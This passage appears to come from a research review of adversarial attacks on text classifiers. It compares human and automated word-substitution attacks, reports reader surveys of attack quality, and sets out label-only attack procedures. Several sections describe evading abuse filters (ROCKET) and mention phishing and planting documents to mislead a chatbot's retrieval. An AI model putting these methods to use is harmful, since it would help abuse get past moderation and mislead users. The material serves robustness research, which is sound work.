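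Among the altered reviews that kept their sentiment, those with a larger share of changed words tended to be rated less natural (correlation −0.31, 95% confidence interval −0.38 to −0.24). The share of changed words accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ratings (r² ≈ 0.10). Much of the rest presumably comes from the choice of words, the original reviews and disagreement between raters. The genetic attack's successful examples changed almost as many words as people's did, but lost no naturalness.

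The correlation pools all five attackers, so it may partly reflect other differences between them. A more controlled test would use one attack and have readers rate several versions of the same review, each with more changes than the last.

### Did people write more natural text?

Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between people's successful examples and any program's, and conclude that their quality is similar. There is too little data to establish that. At most 48 human successes kept their sentiment, and the interval for the difference between people and the genetic attack runs from 0.12 in favour of people to 1.22 in favour of the program. The results are therefore consistent with both no difference and a very large one.

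The intervals are also unusually wide because Mozes and colleagues allowed for 20 comparisons, although their table contains only 13. This is a sensible precaution against chance findings, but it makes real differences harder to detect. Converted to an ordinary 95% interval, the genetic attack's advantage over people would run from about 0.1 to 1.0 and exclude zero, and BAE would narrowly beat TextFooler. The experiment is better evidence that people did not clearly outperform the programs than that the two are equal. (Dyrmishi and colleagues later put all four of these attacks before a larger group of readers, though without human-made examples.)

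### Are people more efficient?

The paper claims that people need far fewer queries than the programs, with 10.9 per successful example compared with hundreds or thousands. This figure must count only the changes up to the first success, because workers had to submit at least 15 changes.

Failed attempts and spoiled reviews add to the cost. People used 17.5 queries on reviews where they failed. The formula for queries per valid example gives a fairer comparison, with "valid" meaning here that the review kept its sentiment. The averages of queries cover only texts that kept their sentiment, so the results are approximate:

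| Attacker | Queries per attempt | Queries per valid example |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the importance scores | 14 | 50 |
| People, with the scores calculated once | 245 | 870 |
| TextFooler | 523 | 570 |
| BAE | 374 | 1,060 |
| Genetic attack | 6,350 | 19,300 |
| Particle swarm | 140,956 | 172,000 |

The first row uses the count from Mozes and colleagues, who say in a footnote that they left out the queries needed to compute the coloured importance scores. Those scores take one query per word, which averaged 231 per IMDB review in Ghosh and Rusert's test. The second row adds 231 queries to each human attempt, and people then need more queries per valid example than TextFooler. If the interface recalculated the scores after every change, they would need more than 11,000.

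Including these queries is fair only if the scores helped, and the evidence that they did is weak. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found almost no link between a word's importance and how early workers changed it ($r = -0.05$). Reviews in which workers had changed more important words did succeed more often ($r = 0.26$), but changing important words may also help when a worker picks them without looking at the colours. A group of workers without the colours would have shown whether the scores helped.

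People also took much longer than TextFooler would. The main task took them 111 minutes on average for four reviews, or about 28 minutes each. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, so some workers must have taken far longer than others, and a few may have left the page open. The time also includes the compulsory changes after a success. At the speed measured in the BERT-Attack paper, TextFooler's 515 queries would take about 19 seconds. Particle swarm would need about an hour and a half for its 140,956 queries if each ran as fast as TextFooler's.

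Mozes and colleagues paid each worker $12.40. If that covered all four reviews of the main task, each human-written example that kept its sentiment cost about $11, excluding the cost of checking it. Using people is therefore efficient only for an attacker who must minimise queries and can afford the labour.

Low query counts are also less impressive when the meaning is allowed to change. Berger and colleagues' unconstrained random picks needed only 16 queries on short film reviews. The human workers did follow rules, but the sentiment still changed in 42% of their successes. Mozes and colleagues suggest limiting the programs to as many queries as people use. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to human skill and how much to the programs not being designed to save queries.

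### The words people chose

Where people clearly differed from the programs was in their vocabulary. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin compared how often the original words and their replacements occur in the classifier's training data. They report differences between natural logarithms, which convert into ratios:

| Attacker | Typical original word, compared with its replacement |
|---|---|
| People | 1.8 times as frequent |
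| Genetic attack | 4.5 times |
| BAE | 7 times |
| Particle swarm | 11 times |
| TextFooler | 12 times |

TextFooler even replaced "story" with "escudos", a former currency of Portugal. Hauser and colleagues had argued that such attacks succeed largely because a classifier can't learn what very rare words imply. People misled RoBERTa in about half of their attempts with much more ordinary words, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. But part of people's success came from replacing a critic's complaint with a word of praise, which makes the classifier's mistake understandable.

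People also replaced opinion words more often than most of the programs did, usually with other opinion words. Among people's replacements, 20.7% appear in a standard list of positive and negative words, compared with 4.3% of BAE's. BAE often replaced an opinion word with something neutral or meaningless.

### People working with the programs

You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people do better with more help. They built an interface with four modes and attacked RoBERTa on short excerpts from film reviews:

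- A program writes the adversarial example alone.
- A person writes it and sees only the classifier's prediction.
- A person picks from the program's suggested words for up to five positions, or types in other words.
- A person writes it with importance scores that update after every change.

People without assistance succeeded least often, while those with help succeeded almost as often as the programs. This is indirect evidence that the displayed scores were useful, and that leaving the queries behind those scores out of the count makes people look more efficient than they were. People in all three modes wrote text that was rated higher for grammar and plausibility than the programs' text, with fewer queries but more effort.

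In one example, a review mentions four friends on a road trip with "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". The PWWS attack replaced "blue" with a synonym for "sad", producing "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer". A person who saw which words mattered wrote "Pabst cheap beer" instead, which misled the classifier almost as strongly.

This was only a pilot. You and Lowd both made and rated the 532 examples, so they knew which ones came from a program and had reason to hope the human ones were better. They planned a study with about 54 participants and independent raters, which would be a much stronger test.

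People attack differently when they can write freely than when they can only swap words. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) point out that real attackers make much larger edits and learn from each other's successes. Training a classifier on existing word-substitution attacks did not reliably help it withstand later human attacks. The researchers then trained a text generator on earlier human attacks and had it write similar ones. On ANLI, a dataset in which people write statements to mislead a model about what follows from a text, adding these examples to the training data raised accuracy on a later round of human attacks from 32.5% to 43.4%.

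Sinha and colleagues also found that neither a high success rate nor correct labels predicted which generator's examples would help most in defending a classifier against people. An attack can therefore score well on both measures and still produce examples of little use for that defense.

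## Nine attacks judged by 378 readers: the 2023 survey

Morris and colleagues had readers judge two automated attacks, and Mozes and colleagues had them judge four. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people about nine attacks, using the same questions for each attack. Most earlier checks were far smaller, and the people who ran them had usually invented the attack.

### Small studies by the attacks' inventors

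Dyrmishi and colleagues counted the readers who had evaluated each published attack. TextFooler had two. BAE, BERT-Attack and the particle swarm attack had three each, CLARE had five and PWWS had six. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues had 20 volunteers, but the paper on its faster version used no readers. TextBugger, which mostly misspells words, had 297, but they judged the naturalness of single words rather than sentences. The count omits the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, in which 240 people rated texts.

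In *AdvExpander* (2020), which introduces a rival attack, readers correctly labelled 84.0% of film reviews altered by TextFooler, compared with 88.0% of the originals. When they judged whether two questions had the same meaning, accuracy fell further, from 85.0% to 71.5%. One bad synonym, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer", can change the answer for a pair of questions, while a long film review contains many other clues.

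Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried to make such checks comparable. They require an adversarial example to fool the classifier, resemble the original, read fluently and keep the original's label. A program can estimate the first three, but they argue that only people can judge whether the label still holds. They also tuned each attack until the victim model's accuracy fell to about the same level, so that a weak attack could not look good just because it changed little of the text.

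Readers judged whether the altered text was a good paraphrase, how natural it read, and what sentiment it expressed. The table shows their answers for restaurant reviews of up to 50 words, after each attack had cut an LSTM's accuracy from 97% to roughly 75%. The comparison attacks, HotFlip and TYC, use the victim model's internals. Each row covers 50 texts.

| Text | Bad paraphrase | Natural | Same sentiment | Seconds per text |
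|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | 72% | 86% | – |
| TextFooler | 19% | 74% | 69% | 1.0 |
| HotFlip | 81% | 48% | 57% | 0.3 |
| TYC | 91% | 28% | 33% | 1.2 |

The slowest attack produced the worst text, and the second slowest produced the best. Of the three, only TextFooler limits its substitutes to words of similar meaning, which explains the ranking better than generation time does.

Xu and colleagues conclude that all three attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment of the review, and that they do so more as they get stronger. The first claim has good support, since readers took 27% of HotFlip's texts for the opposite opinion. The second is poorly supported, because HotFlip's share of texts with preserved sentiment rose from 44% to 57% when Xu and colleagues made the attack stronger. With 50 texts per setting, that rise may be due to chance.

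*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) asked readers similar questions. They again found TextFooler's sentences the most natural, but the paper's own attack preserved the sentiment better. An attack can therefore rate higher than another on naturalness but lower on validity, so a survey has to measure both.

### The design of the survey

Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, on IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and short film reviews. They ran the nine attacks with the TextAttack library, producing 25,283 successful adversarial examples. Readers saw only texts of 50 words or fewer.

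Seven of the nine attacks appear in earlier sections. The other two are a greedy search that Kuleshov and colleagues published in 2018 and the improved genetic attack (IGA), a 2019 variant of the genetic attack.

The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Readers saw five altered and five original texts in random order, one at a time. For each, they gave the sentiment, said whether it respects grammar rules, rated how clear its meaning is from 1 to 4, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they chose the computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
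2. Readers saw four more altered texts and learned how many words the attack had changed in each. They had to pick exactly that many.
3. The same four texts appeared next to their originals. Readers said whether the attack had added grammar errors and rated from 1 to 4 whether it had kept the meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 178 participants through LinkedIn and university networks and 200 through Prolific, a website for paid studies, where each earned £3. Of the 378, 136 were native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited working proficiency.

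To test whether differences could be due to chance, the researchers compared percentages with proportion tests and graded answers with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the answers. They used Pearson correlations to examine the effect of the share of words changed. They counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 1% of the time.

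These are the main results, with the attacks grouped by search method:

| Attack | Search | Correct label | Suspected | Changed words found | Added grammar errors | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Ranking | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | Ranking | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 48.0% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Ranking | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 55.4% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
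| BAE | Ranking | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 43.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| CLARE | Best edit at each position | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 16.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| Faster genetic | Population | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 34.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| Improved genetic | Population | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 47.0% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Particle swarm | Population | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
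| All altered texts | | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 40.6% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Originals | | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – | 3.44 | – |

### Validity

Readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and to 88.78% of the originals. The rate for the originals is below 100%, which shows that some short reviews are ambiguous before anyone alters them.

TextFooler, the Kuleshov attack and the two genetic attacks showed no significant drop. All four take their substitutes from counter-fitted word embeddings. BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to fill a gap, scored 55.4%, little better than chance. Their sentences are often clear, but they express a different opinion from the original.

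TextFooler's 85.9% is close to the 84.0% in *AdvExpander*, but this score shows only that readers can still tell whether the critic liked the film. TextFooler's average rating for preserving meaning was 2.47, about halfway between the ratings "somehow" and "almost".

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found a higher failure rate in building *Adversarial GLUE*, a collection of test texts made with 14 methods. Around 90% of the machine-made examples were invalid or ambiguous. Part of the difference comes from their counting rule, which required at least four of five annotators to choose the original label. If each reader is right 71.86% of the time, independently of the others, only 57% of texts would pass that test. By the same calculation, 90% of the survey's original texts would pass. Wang and colleagues also kept only texts that fooled several models, and texts whose meaning has changed are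 especially likely to do that. Some of their tasks were also harder than judging sentiment.

### Suspicion and the changed words

Readers suspected a computer was involved in 60.33% of altered texts and 21.43% of originals. With equal numbers of each, readers would have been right 69.5% of the time, close to the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues measured for TextFooler in 2020.

The participants knew that a program had altered some of the texts, so they were looking for flaws. People who read reviews for other reasons would probably notice fewer flaws. Professional speakers suspected more of the altered texts (64.6%) than native speakers did (57.0%). Dyrmishi and colleagues call this higher accuracy, but they don't report how often each group suspected originals, so the professionals may have been more suspicious of all the texts.

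An altered text must keep its label and raise no suspicion to be effective and go unnoticed. If validity and suspicion were independent, about 29% of the altered texts would meet both conditions, compared with 70% of the originals.

Readers found 52.38% of the changed words when they knew how many to look for. Guessing at random would have found about 23%, the average share of words that the attacks had changed in those texts. Guessing but skipping words like "the", which the attacks rarely change, would find somewhat more. CLARE's changes were the hardest to find, perhaps because it also inserts and merges words, while readers had been told only about replacements.

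Readers who weren't told how many words had been altered found 45.28% of them. This result isn't directly comparable with the one for readers who were told, because the first group marked words only in texts they already suspected, and could mark as many as they liked. Dyrmishi and colleagues nevertheless treat the difference as the benefit of knowing the number.

Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which was hardly more than the share of originals they suspected. The same person answered both questions, so a reader who spotted an odd word may have judged the text more harshly on both.

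### The mismatch over grammar

Readers saw added grammar errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while the checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. The gap for added errors alone may be wider, because the checker's figure includes errors that were already in the original texts.

LanguageTool misses a wrong word that breaks no grammar rule. Many readers probably reported such words as grammar errors anyway, since the questionnaire gave them no other place to report them when comparing the two versions. Native speakers reported added errors more often (45.0% of texts) than people with limited proficiency (31.7%).

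Dyrmishi and colleagues report that, in the first part of the questionnaire, readers saw errors in 38.9% of altered texts, and more often in texts they took for human writing. They conclude that grammar does not explain why readers suspect a text was not written by a human. They also report that readers saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words, although LanguageTool found more in them.

The likeliest explanation is that they read the answers backwards. The question was whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that it has no errors. Two things support this:

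- BERT-Attack has the lowest rate of errors in the first part (23.7%) and the highest rate of added errors in the third (55.4%). For CLARE it is the other way round (53.8% and 16.4%). Across the nine attacks the correlation is about −0.9, when one would expect it to be positive.
- With the answers reversed, readers and LanguageTool agree that errors increase with the number of changed words.

If so, readers found only 38.9% of the altered texts grammatical. They suspected 44.6% of the grammatical texts and 73.0% of the ungrammatical ones, so bad grammar makes readers suspicious. The question about added errors is worded differently, and the mismatch between 40.6% and 17.7% remains. Dyrmishi (2023) released the participants' answers with the altered texts in *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*, so anyone can check this.

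### Do the slower searches read better?

Dyrmishi and colleagues sort the attacks into three families, which use language models, evolutionary search and greedy search. The first family is defined by where its substitutes come from, and the other two by how they search. If sorted by search method, BERT-Attack and BAE would belong with the other ranking attacks.

Suspicion barely differs by type of search, averaging 60.4% for the four ranking attacks, 59.9% for the Kuleshov attack and CLARE, and 58.0% for the three population searches. Within the last group, the faster genetic attack drew the least suspicion of all nine attacks (46.5%), and particle swarm, the search that uses the most queries, drew the most (68.5%). In the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, particle swarm used about 40 times as many queries as the faster genetic attack.

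The survey doesn't show how many queries or how much running time better text requires, because Dyrmishi and colleagues recorded neither. It also can't show whether a slow search helps by changing fewer words, which was the main way greedy search improved on ranking in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately drew texts from every level of change, in steps of five percentage points up to 40%, so that each attack would appear with many and with few changes. This is a sensible way to study the effect of the changes themselves, but it removes the advantage of an attack that usually needs only a few.

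The share of words changed can matter a lot, as particle swarm's results show. Mozes and colleagues found that its successful texts lost less naturalness than TextFooler's when it changed 5.4% of the words in long reviews. In the survey, it changed roughly 27% of the words in much shorter texts, and readers suspected its texts more often than TextFooler's. Its substitutes aren't screened for similarity, so they probably look worse individually, and the attack reads well only when it needs few of them.

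The balance was also incomplete because the two genetic attacks stop at 20% of words changed, while the other seven went up to 40%. The faster genetic attack changed about 12% of the words in its texts, estimated from the midpoint of each step. Suspicion rises with the share of words changed, so the 20% limit explains some of this attack's 22-point lead over particle swarm. Readers judged the faster genetic attack only 101 times, compared with 192 to 233 times for each of the seven non-genetic attacks. The margin of error for its 46.5% is about ten points either way, so its lead over BAE, at 50.6%, could easily be chance.

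Comparing the two genetic attacks avoids the problem of the limit. They search in similar ways and take their substitutes from the same embeddings, but only the faster genetic attack uses a language model to reject words that don't fit the context. Readers suspected 46.5% of its texts and 59.1% of those from the improved genetic attack. With so few answers the difference isn't conclusive, but it suggests, as the 2020 experiments did, that an attack's constraints affect the quality of its texts.

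The heavy changes also make all the attacks look worse than they would in normal use. More than a quarter of the answers in the first part concern texts where an attack changed 35% to 40% of the words. TextFooler changed about 27% of the words on average, compared with 18.9% in the 2020 test on short film reviews. This should affect the validity figures less, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and validity.

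Readers may also miss more changes in longer and more formal writing. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing had trouble finding the paragraph altered with synonyms in research papers, even though they knew each paper had been altered. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 participants judged false personal stories and found the altered versions as realistic as the originals.

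### Six attacks on the Pareto front

No attack was best on every criterion. Dyrmishi and colleagues show this with a Pareto front. An attack is on the front if no other attack is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For example, TextFooler beats PWWS on validity, suspicion and clarity, so PWWS is not on the front if those are the only criteria.

They report that six of the nine attacks lie on the front and conclude that different attacks suit different threats. They don't name the six attacks or the criteria they used, and the count depends heavily on which criteria are chosen. With all eight measures as published, including both versions of the grammar and detection questions, all nine attacks are on the front because each beats every other on at least one measure. With only validity and suspicion, the front contains just the two genetic attacks, both of which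 had the 20% limit.

A front with six attacks is also weak evidence of a real trade-off, because if nine attacks had random, unrelated scores on four criteria, about six would lie on it on average. The clearest trade-off in the table is between the language-model attacks and the rest. BAE and CLARE raise less suspicion than TextFooler, but their texts lose the original label about three times as often.

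The criteria did not include generation time. Adding it could return a fast attack like TextFooler to the Pareto front, even if the genetic attacks produce text that reads better.

### Does an attacker need natural text?

The survey assumes that a good attack must produce text that looks human. Chen, Gao and colleagues had already disputed this in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022). Someone posting abuse on a website wants to get past the filter and insult the reader. The reader may well notice the tampering, but the insult still works.

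Chen and colleagues therefore rank the attacker's aims, putting fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries ahead of making small changes and writing well. They also object that most attacks need the victim model's confidence scores, while a real filter only accepts or rejects a message, and that ordinary abusers have no training in language models.

Their alternative, ROCKET, copies tricks that people use on social media. It adds harmless words to the message, then splits or misspells words at random ("foo lish", "foo1ish") until the filter no longer flags the text. They tested it against BERT on ten datasets, with attacks that had access only to the output label. The table gives the success rate and number of queries for abusive tweets. Three annotators per text scored how well it preserved the original meaning, from 0 to 2, on samples from two datasets of abusive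 messages.

| Attack | Success | Queries | Abusive meaning kept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| Particle swarm | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

On abusive messages, ROCKET succeeds most often of these five attacks, needs the fewest queries and keeps the insult almost intact, whereas PWWS turned "toaster" into "wassailer" in one message. A substitution attack has to replace the offensive words to get past the filter, and those words carry the insult. DeepWordBug, an older attack that only misspells words, misled BERT on more of the tweets than ROCKET did at its stronger setting (85.4%), but it scored only 1.03 for preserved meaning.

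The experiment is less realistic than it sounds, though. ROCKET appends the word "peace" 180 times to abusive messages. That adds over a thousand characters to tweets that average 14 words, when an ordinary tweet may contain only 280 characters. Perplexity fell by 98% because a word repeated 180 times is very easy to predict. Chen and colleagues instead suspect that it fell because the language model was trained on informal writing.

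They concede that spam and fake news work better when fluent, and their results support this. ROCKET succeeded on at most 7.2% of texts in the four news and spam datasets, but it misled the classifier on 97.2% of computer-generated product reviews after adding the word "up" eleven times. The annotators gave its fake reviews 1.78 out of 2 because the reviews were still fake, but nobody asked them whether a shopper would believe the reviews.

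Another reason to want natural text, according to Zang and colleagues, is that a defender can easily deal with clumsy examples. Chen and colleagues' test of one defence suggests otherwise. The defence, which looks for rare words that may have replaced common ones, detected 86.0% of TextFooler's abusive tweets but only 30.0% of ROCKET's. However, it was designed for word substitutions, so a spelling corrector or a rule against repeating a word 180 times would be a fairer test of ROCKET.

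Whether an attack needs natural text depends on whether a person reads it and what the attacker wants from that person. A phishing email has to persuade someone to click a link, so awkward wording can ruin it. But a person may never read a document planted in a database to mislead a chatbot's search program, and in that case its style doesn't matter.

That changes if the operators inspect the database. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators flagged 14.7% of the fluent planted documents as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of those from an earlier method. Researchers still use the data that Chen and colleagues collected to measure naturalness. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), readers rated altered texts from two of those datasets slightly more natural than the originals. On one dataset, the altered texts scored 4.11 out of 5 and the originals 3.93.

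Abuse lies between the two cases because a person reads it but only has to understand it. The relevant measure in the 2023 survey is therefore validity, on which four of the nine attacks score nearly as well as unaltered text. A phishing attacker also needs to avoid suspicion, but readers found almost half of the texts suspicious even for the attack that did best on this measure.

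## Attacks designed for few queries or little time

Most of the attacks described so far use the victim model's confidence scores and stop at the first sentence that misleads the model. In two situations, the number of queries or the time available is limited in advance. An outside attacker may see only the predicted label and have a limited number of queries per text. A developer who trains a model to resist attacks needs thousands of adversarial examples for every pass through the training data, and has only a few seconds to generate each one.

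### When the victim model returns only a label

Word importance ranking needs the model's scores, because masking a single word usually shifts the correct label's score a little but rarely changes the predicted label. An attacker who sees only labels therefore learns almost nothing from such a query.

Most label-only attacks have two stages, as *LimeAttack* (2023) summarises. They first replace words at random until the label changes, which usually produces a very poor sentence. They then use their remaining queries to bring that sentence closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

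The first stage determines whether the attack succeeds, and the second affects only the quality of the adversarial text. Attacks that share a first stage succeed on the same input texts, so comparing their average quality scores is fair.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, use this procedure as follows:

1. **Random start.** The attack replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random picks from their 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings until the label changes.
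2. **Restoring words.** For each changed word, a sentence encoder measures how similar the text would be to the original if that word came back. The attack queries these versions, starting with the most similar, and keeps the first that still misleads the victim. It then recalculates the similarities and repeats the process until it can't restore any more words.
3. **Better substitutes.** For each word that is still changed, the attack queries five random synonyms and keeps the one that gives the most similar misleading text. It then looks for a better synonym near that one.
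4. **Rebuilding.** The attack goes back to the original text and inserts the new substitutes one by one until the label changes. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally returns the most similar misleading text it has found.

To find the better synonym in step 3, the attack estimates the direction in the embedding space in which similarity rises. Let $\bar v$ be the vector of the current substitute and $\bar s$ the similarity of the text that contains it. The attack draws five synonyms of the substitute, with vectors $v_j$ and similarities $s_j$, and computes

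$$u=\sum_j \frac{s_j-\bar s}{\sum_l |s_l-\bar s|}\,(v_j-\bar v)$$

Suppose the current similarity is 0.80 and there are only two synonyms, with similarities of 0.86 and 0.78. Their weights are 0.75 and −0.25, so the attack moves towards the first and, less strongly, away from the second. This step takes no queries because the encoder runs on the attacker's own computer.

According to Liu and colleagues, restoring words takes between $n$ and $n(n+1)/2$ queries if the random start changed $n$ words. In their test on a small convolutional network, the start changed 39% of the words in short film reviews, or about 8 of 20, which gives 8 to 36 queries. In IMDB reviews, it changed 31%, or about 67 of 215, which gives 67 to 2,278 queries.

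The earlier attack *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) treats the second stage as a problem of continuous optimisation. It describes the altered text by one vector $p_i$ per word, which points from the original word to its substitute and is zero if the word is unchanged. With $\gamma_i$ for the size of each shift, it minimises

$$-\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x')+0.1\sum_i\lVert p_i\rVert^2+0.1\sum_i|\gamma_i|$$

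on the condition that the label stays wrong. The first term rewards similarity between the original $x$ and the altered text $x'$, the second favours close substitutes, and the third favours few changes. The attack shifts all the vectors slightly at random, turns the result back into words, and uses the change in similarity to decide where to move next. It improves a single text, whereas the first label-only attack, a genetic algorithm that Maheshwary and colleagues published in 2021, has to spread its queries over a population.

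### Results with 1,000 queries

Liu and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 queries per text. Against BERT, the shared random start misled the model on nearly every text and left its accuracy at 2.8% or less. The table shows the average similarity to the original and the share of words changed:

| Attack | Film reviews | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only genetic attack | 0.625, 14.5% | 0.605, 17.8% | 0.719, 10.4% | 0.832, 5.6% |
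| TextHoaxer | 0.673, 11.9% | 0.632, 15.8% | 0.738, 9.6% | 0.847, 5.2% |
| HQA-Attack | 0.742, 11.1% | 0.738, 11.0% | 0.819, 6.8% | 0.892, 3.6% |

HQA-Attack improves similarity more than it reduces the number of changed words. On short film reviews, it changes almost as many words as TextHoaxer but chooses substitutes that the encoder scores as more similar to the original. Both attacks maximise the same kind of encoder score that the table uses to evaluate them.

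HQA-Attack improved perplexity less. Liu and colleagues attacked commercial services from Google and Alibaba with 350 queries for each of 100 film reviews. HQA-Attack's texts had a perplexity of 244 on Google's service and 255 on Alibaba's, compared with 253 and 261 for TextHoaxer's.

A test with parts of the attack removed, again on the convolutional network, shows where the improvement comes from:

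| Version of HQA-Attack | Film reviews | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 0.182, 39.2% | 0.305, 43.5% | 0.183, 38.6% | 0.350, 31.0% |
| Without restoring words | 0.744, 12.6% | 0.802, 16.5% | 0.716, 19.3% | 0.729, 17.2% |
| Restoring words, random substitutes | 0.742, 11.7% | 0.793, 11.3% | 0.852, 7.9% | 0.922, 3.9% |
| Full attack | 0.751, 11.2% | 0.827, 8.8% | 0.878, 6.3% | 0.931, 3.3% |

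On long reviews, most of the gain in similarity comes from restoring the original words. Searching for better substitutes adds only 0.009 to 0.034 over picking them at random. The version with random substitutes still beats TextHoaxer on this network, for example by 0.922 to 0.901 on IMDB. (Liu and colleagues report 0.888 for TextHoaxer there, but that figure belongs to a different victim model in the TextHoaxer paper.) Querying more synonyms per word didn't help. Against an LSTM, similarity on film reviews stayed between 0.739 and 0.742 whether the attack tried three, five, seven or nine synonyms.

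The attacks differed less in human judgements than in the encoder's scores. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts per attack and dataset. They gave the correct label to 87.4% of the film reviews altered by HQA-Attack and 84.8% of those altered by TextHoaxer. On the IMDB reviews, the figures were 88.6% for HQA-Attack and 85.4% for TextHoaxer. With 50 texts each, gaps of about three points could easily be due to chance. Ye and colleagues had people rank six attacks' versions of 20 texts by similarity to the original. TextHoaxer and the genetic attack tied at an average rank of 3.39, and the worst attack got 3.67. Random ranking would have given every attack 3.5, so readers saw hardly any difference between them.

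### Smaller budgets and where extra queries stop helping

Liu and colleagues report that HQA-Attack beat TextHoaxer at every budget from 100 to 1,000 queries. A later retest disagrees. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran both attacks with three budgets per dataset, chosen to lie around the number of queries that TextFooler needs. They also introduced an attack of their own, LBA. Each cell gives similarity, share of words changed and perplexity for texts that misled BERT:

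| Texts and queries | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 50 | 0.794, 21.6%, 304 | 0.761, 25.2%, 344 | 0.848, 14.0%, 209 |
| Film reviews, 100 | 0.842, 16.9%, 243 | 0.854, 16.2%, 229 | 0.869, 12.4%, 207 |
| Film reviews, 150 | 0.853, 15.8%, 225 | 0.874, 14.4%, 208 | 0.874, 12.1%, 194 |
| AG News, 100 | 0.788, 25.4%, 475 | 0.718, 33.7%, 585 | 0.850, 14.3%, 293 |
| AG News, 200 | 0.840, 18.1%, 343 | 0.833, 19.6%, 367 | 0.852, 13.7%, 286 |
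| AG News, 300 | 0.842, 17.7%, 337 | 0.865, 14.9%, 293 | 0.865, 12.7%, 278 |
| Yelp, 200 | 0.858, 17.2%, 199 | 0.794, 23.7%, 284 | 0.926, 8.2%, 105 |
| Yelp, 400 | 0.894, 13.7%, 174 | 0.870, 16.7%, 216 | 0.935, 7.3%, 103 |
| Yelp, 600 | 0.910, 11.3%, 140 | 0.900, 12.9%, 168 | 0.942, 6.6%, 97 |
| IMDB, 400 | 0.903, 14.1%, 176 | 0.864, 17.9%, 212 | 0.973, 4.2%, 90 |
| IMDB, 700 | 0.937, 10.0%, 138 | 0.899, 14.0%, 191 | 0.975, 3.9%, 89 |
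| IMDB, 1,000 | 0.945, 8.8%, 133 | 0.929, 10.1%, 153 | 0.977, 3.7%, 88 |

TextHoaxer has the higher similarity in nine of the twelve rows, including all six for long reviews. HQA-Attack probably uses too much of a small budget restoring words one at a time. Against two older, weaker victim models, it overtook TextHoaxer on all four datasets at the largest budget.

The two papers' figures for HQA-Attack are hard to reconcile. With 1,000 queries on IMDB, Liu and colleagues report that it changed 3.6% of the words at a similarity of 0.892, while Guo and colleagues report 10.1% at 0.929. The higher similarity despite more changes suggests that the encoders or their settings differed. Guo and colleagues also count the queries for the random start, which the earlier papers may not have done. It is therefore safer to compare results within each table than between the two.

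More queries improve all three attacks on every dataset, but the gains level off at different budgets. On AG News, TextHoaxer's second hundred queries reduced the share of changed words by 7.4 points, while its third hundred reduced it by 0.4 points, less than a fifth of a word in an average item. HQA-Attack was still improving at the largest budgets, and on IMDB its last 300 queries reduced the number of changed words by about eight per review. LBA improved very little after the smallest budget, and going from 400 to 1,000 queries on IMDB reduced its number of changed words by about one per review.

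The choice of attack matters more than the number of queries. On Yelp, LBA produced better text with 200 queries than TextHoaxer did with 600, by all three measures.

Similarity almost certainly rises with the query budget, because HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer return the most similar text they have found, and an extra query can't make that worse. It is less certain that validity rises too. Guo and colleagues also had ten volunteers label 50 texts per attack, produced after 100 queries for film reviews and 700 for IMDB. Liu and colleagues don't give the budget for their volunteer test, but it was presumably 1,000 queries, as in their main experiment.

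| Correct labels from readers | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 100 queries | 66.0% | 65.2% | 70.4% |
| Film reviews, probably 1,000 | 84.8% | 87.4% | – |
| IMDB, 700 queries | 88.6% | 88.3% | 90.6% |
| IMDB, probably 1,000 | 85.4% | 88.6% | – |

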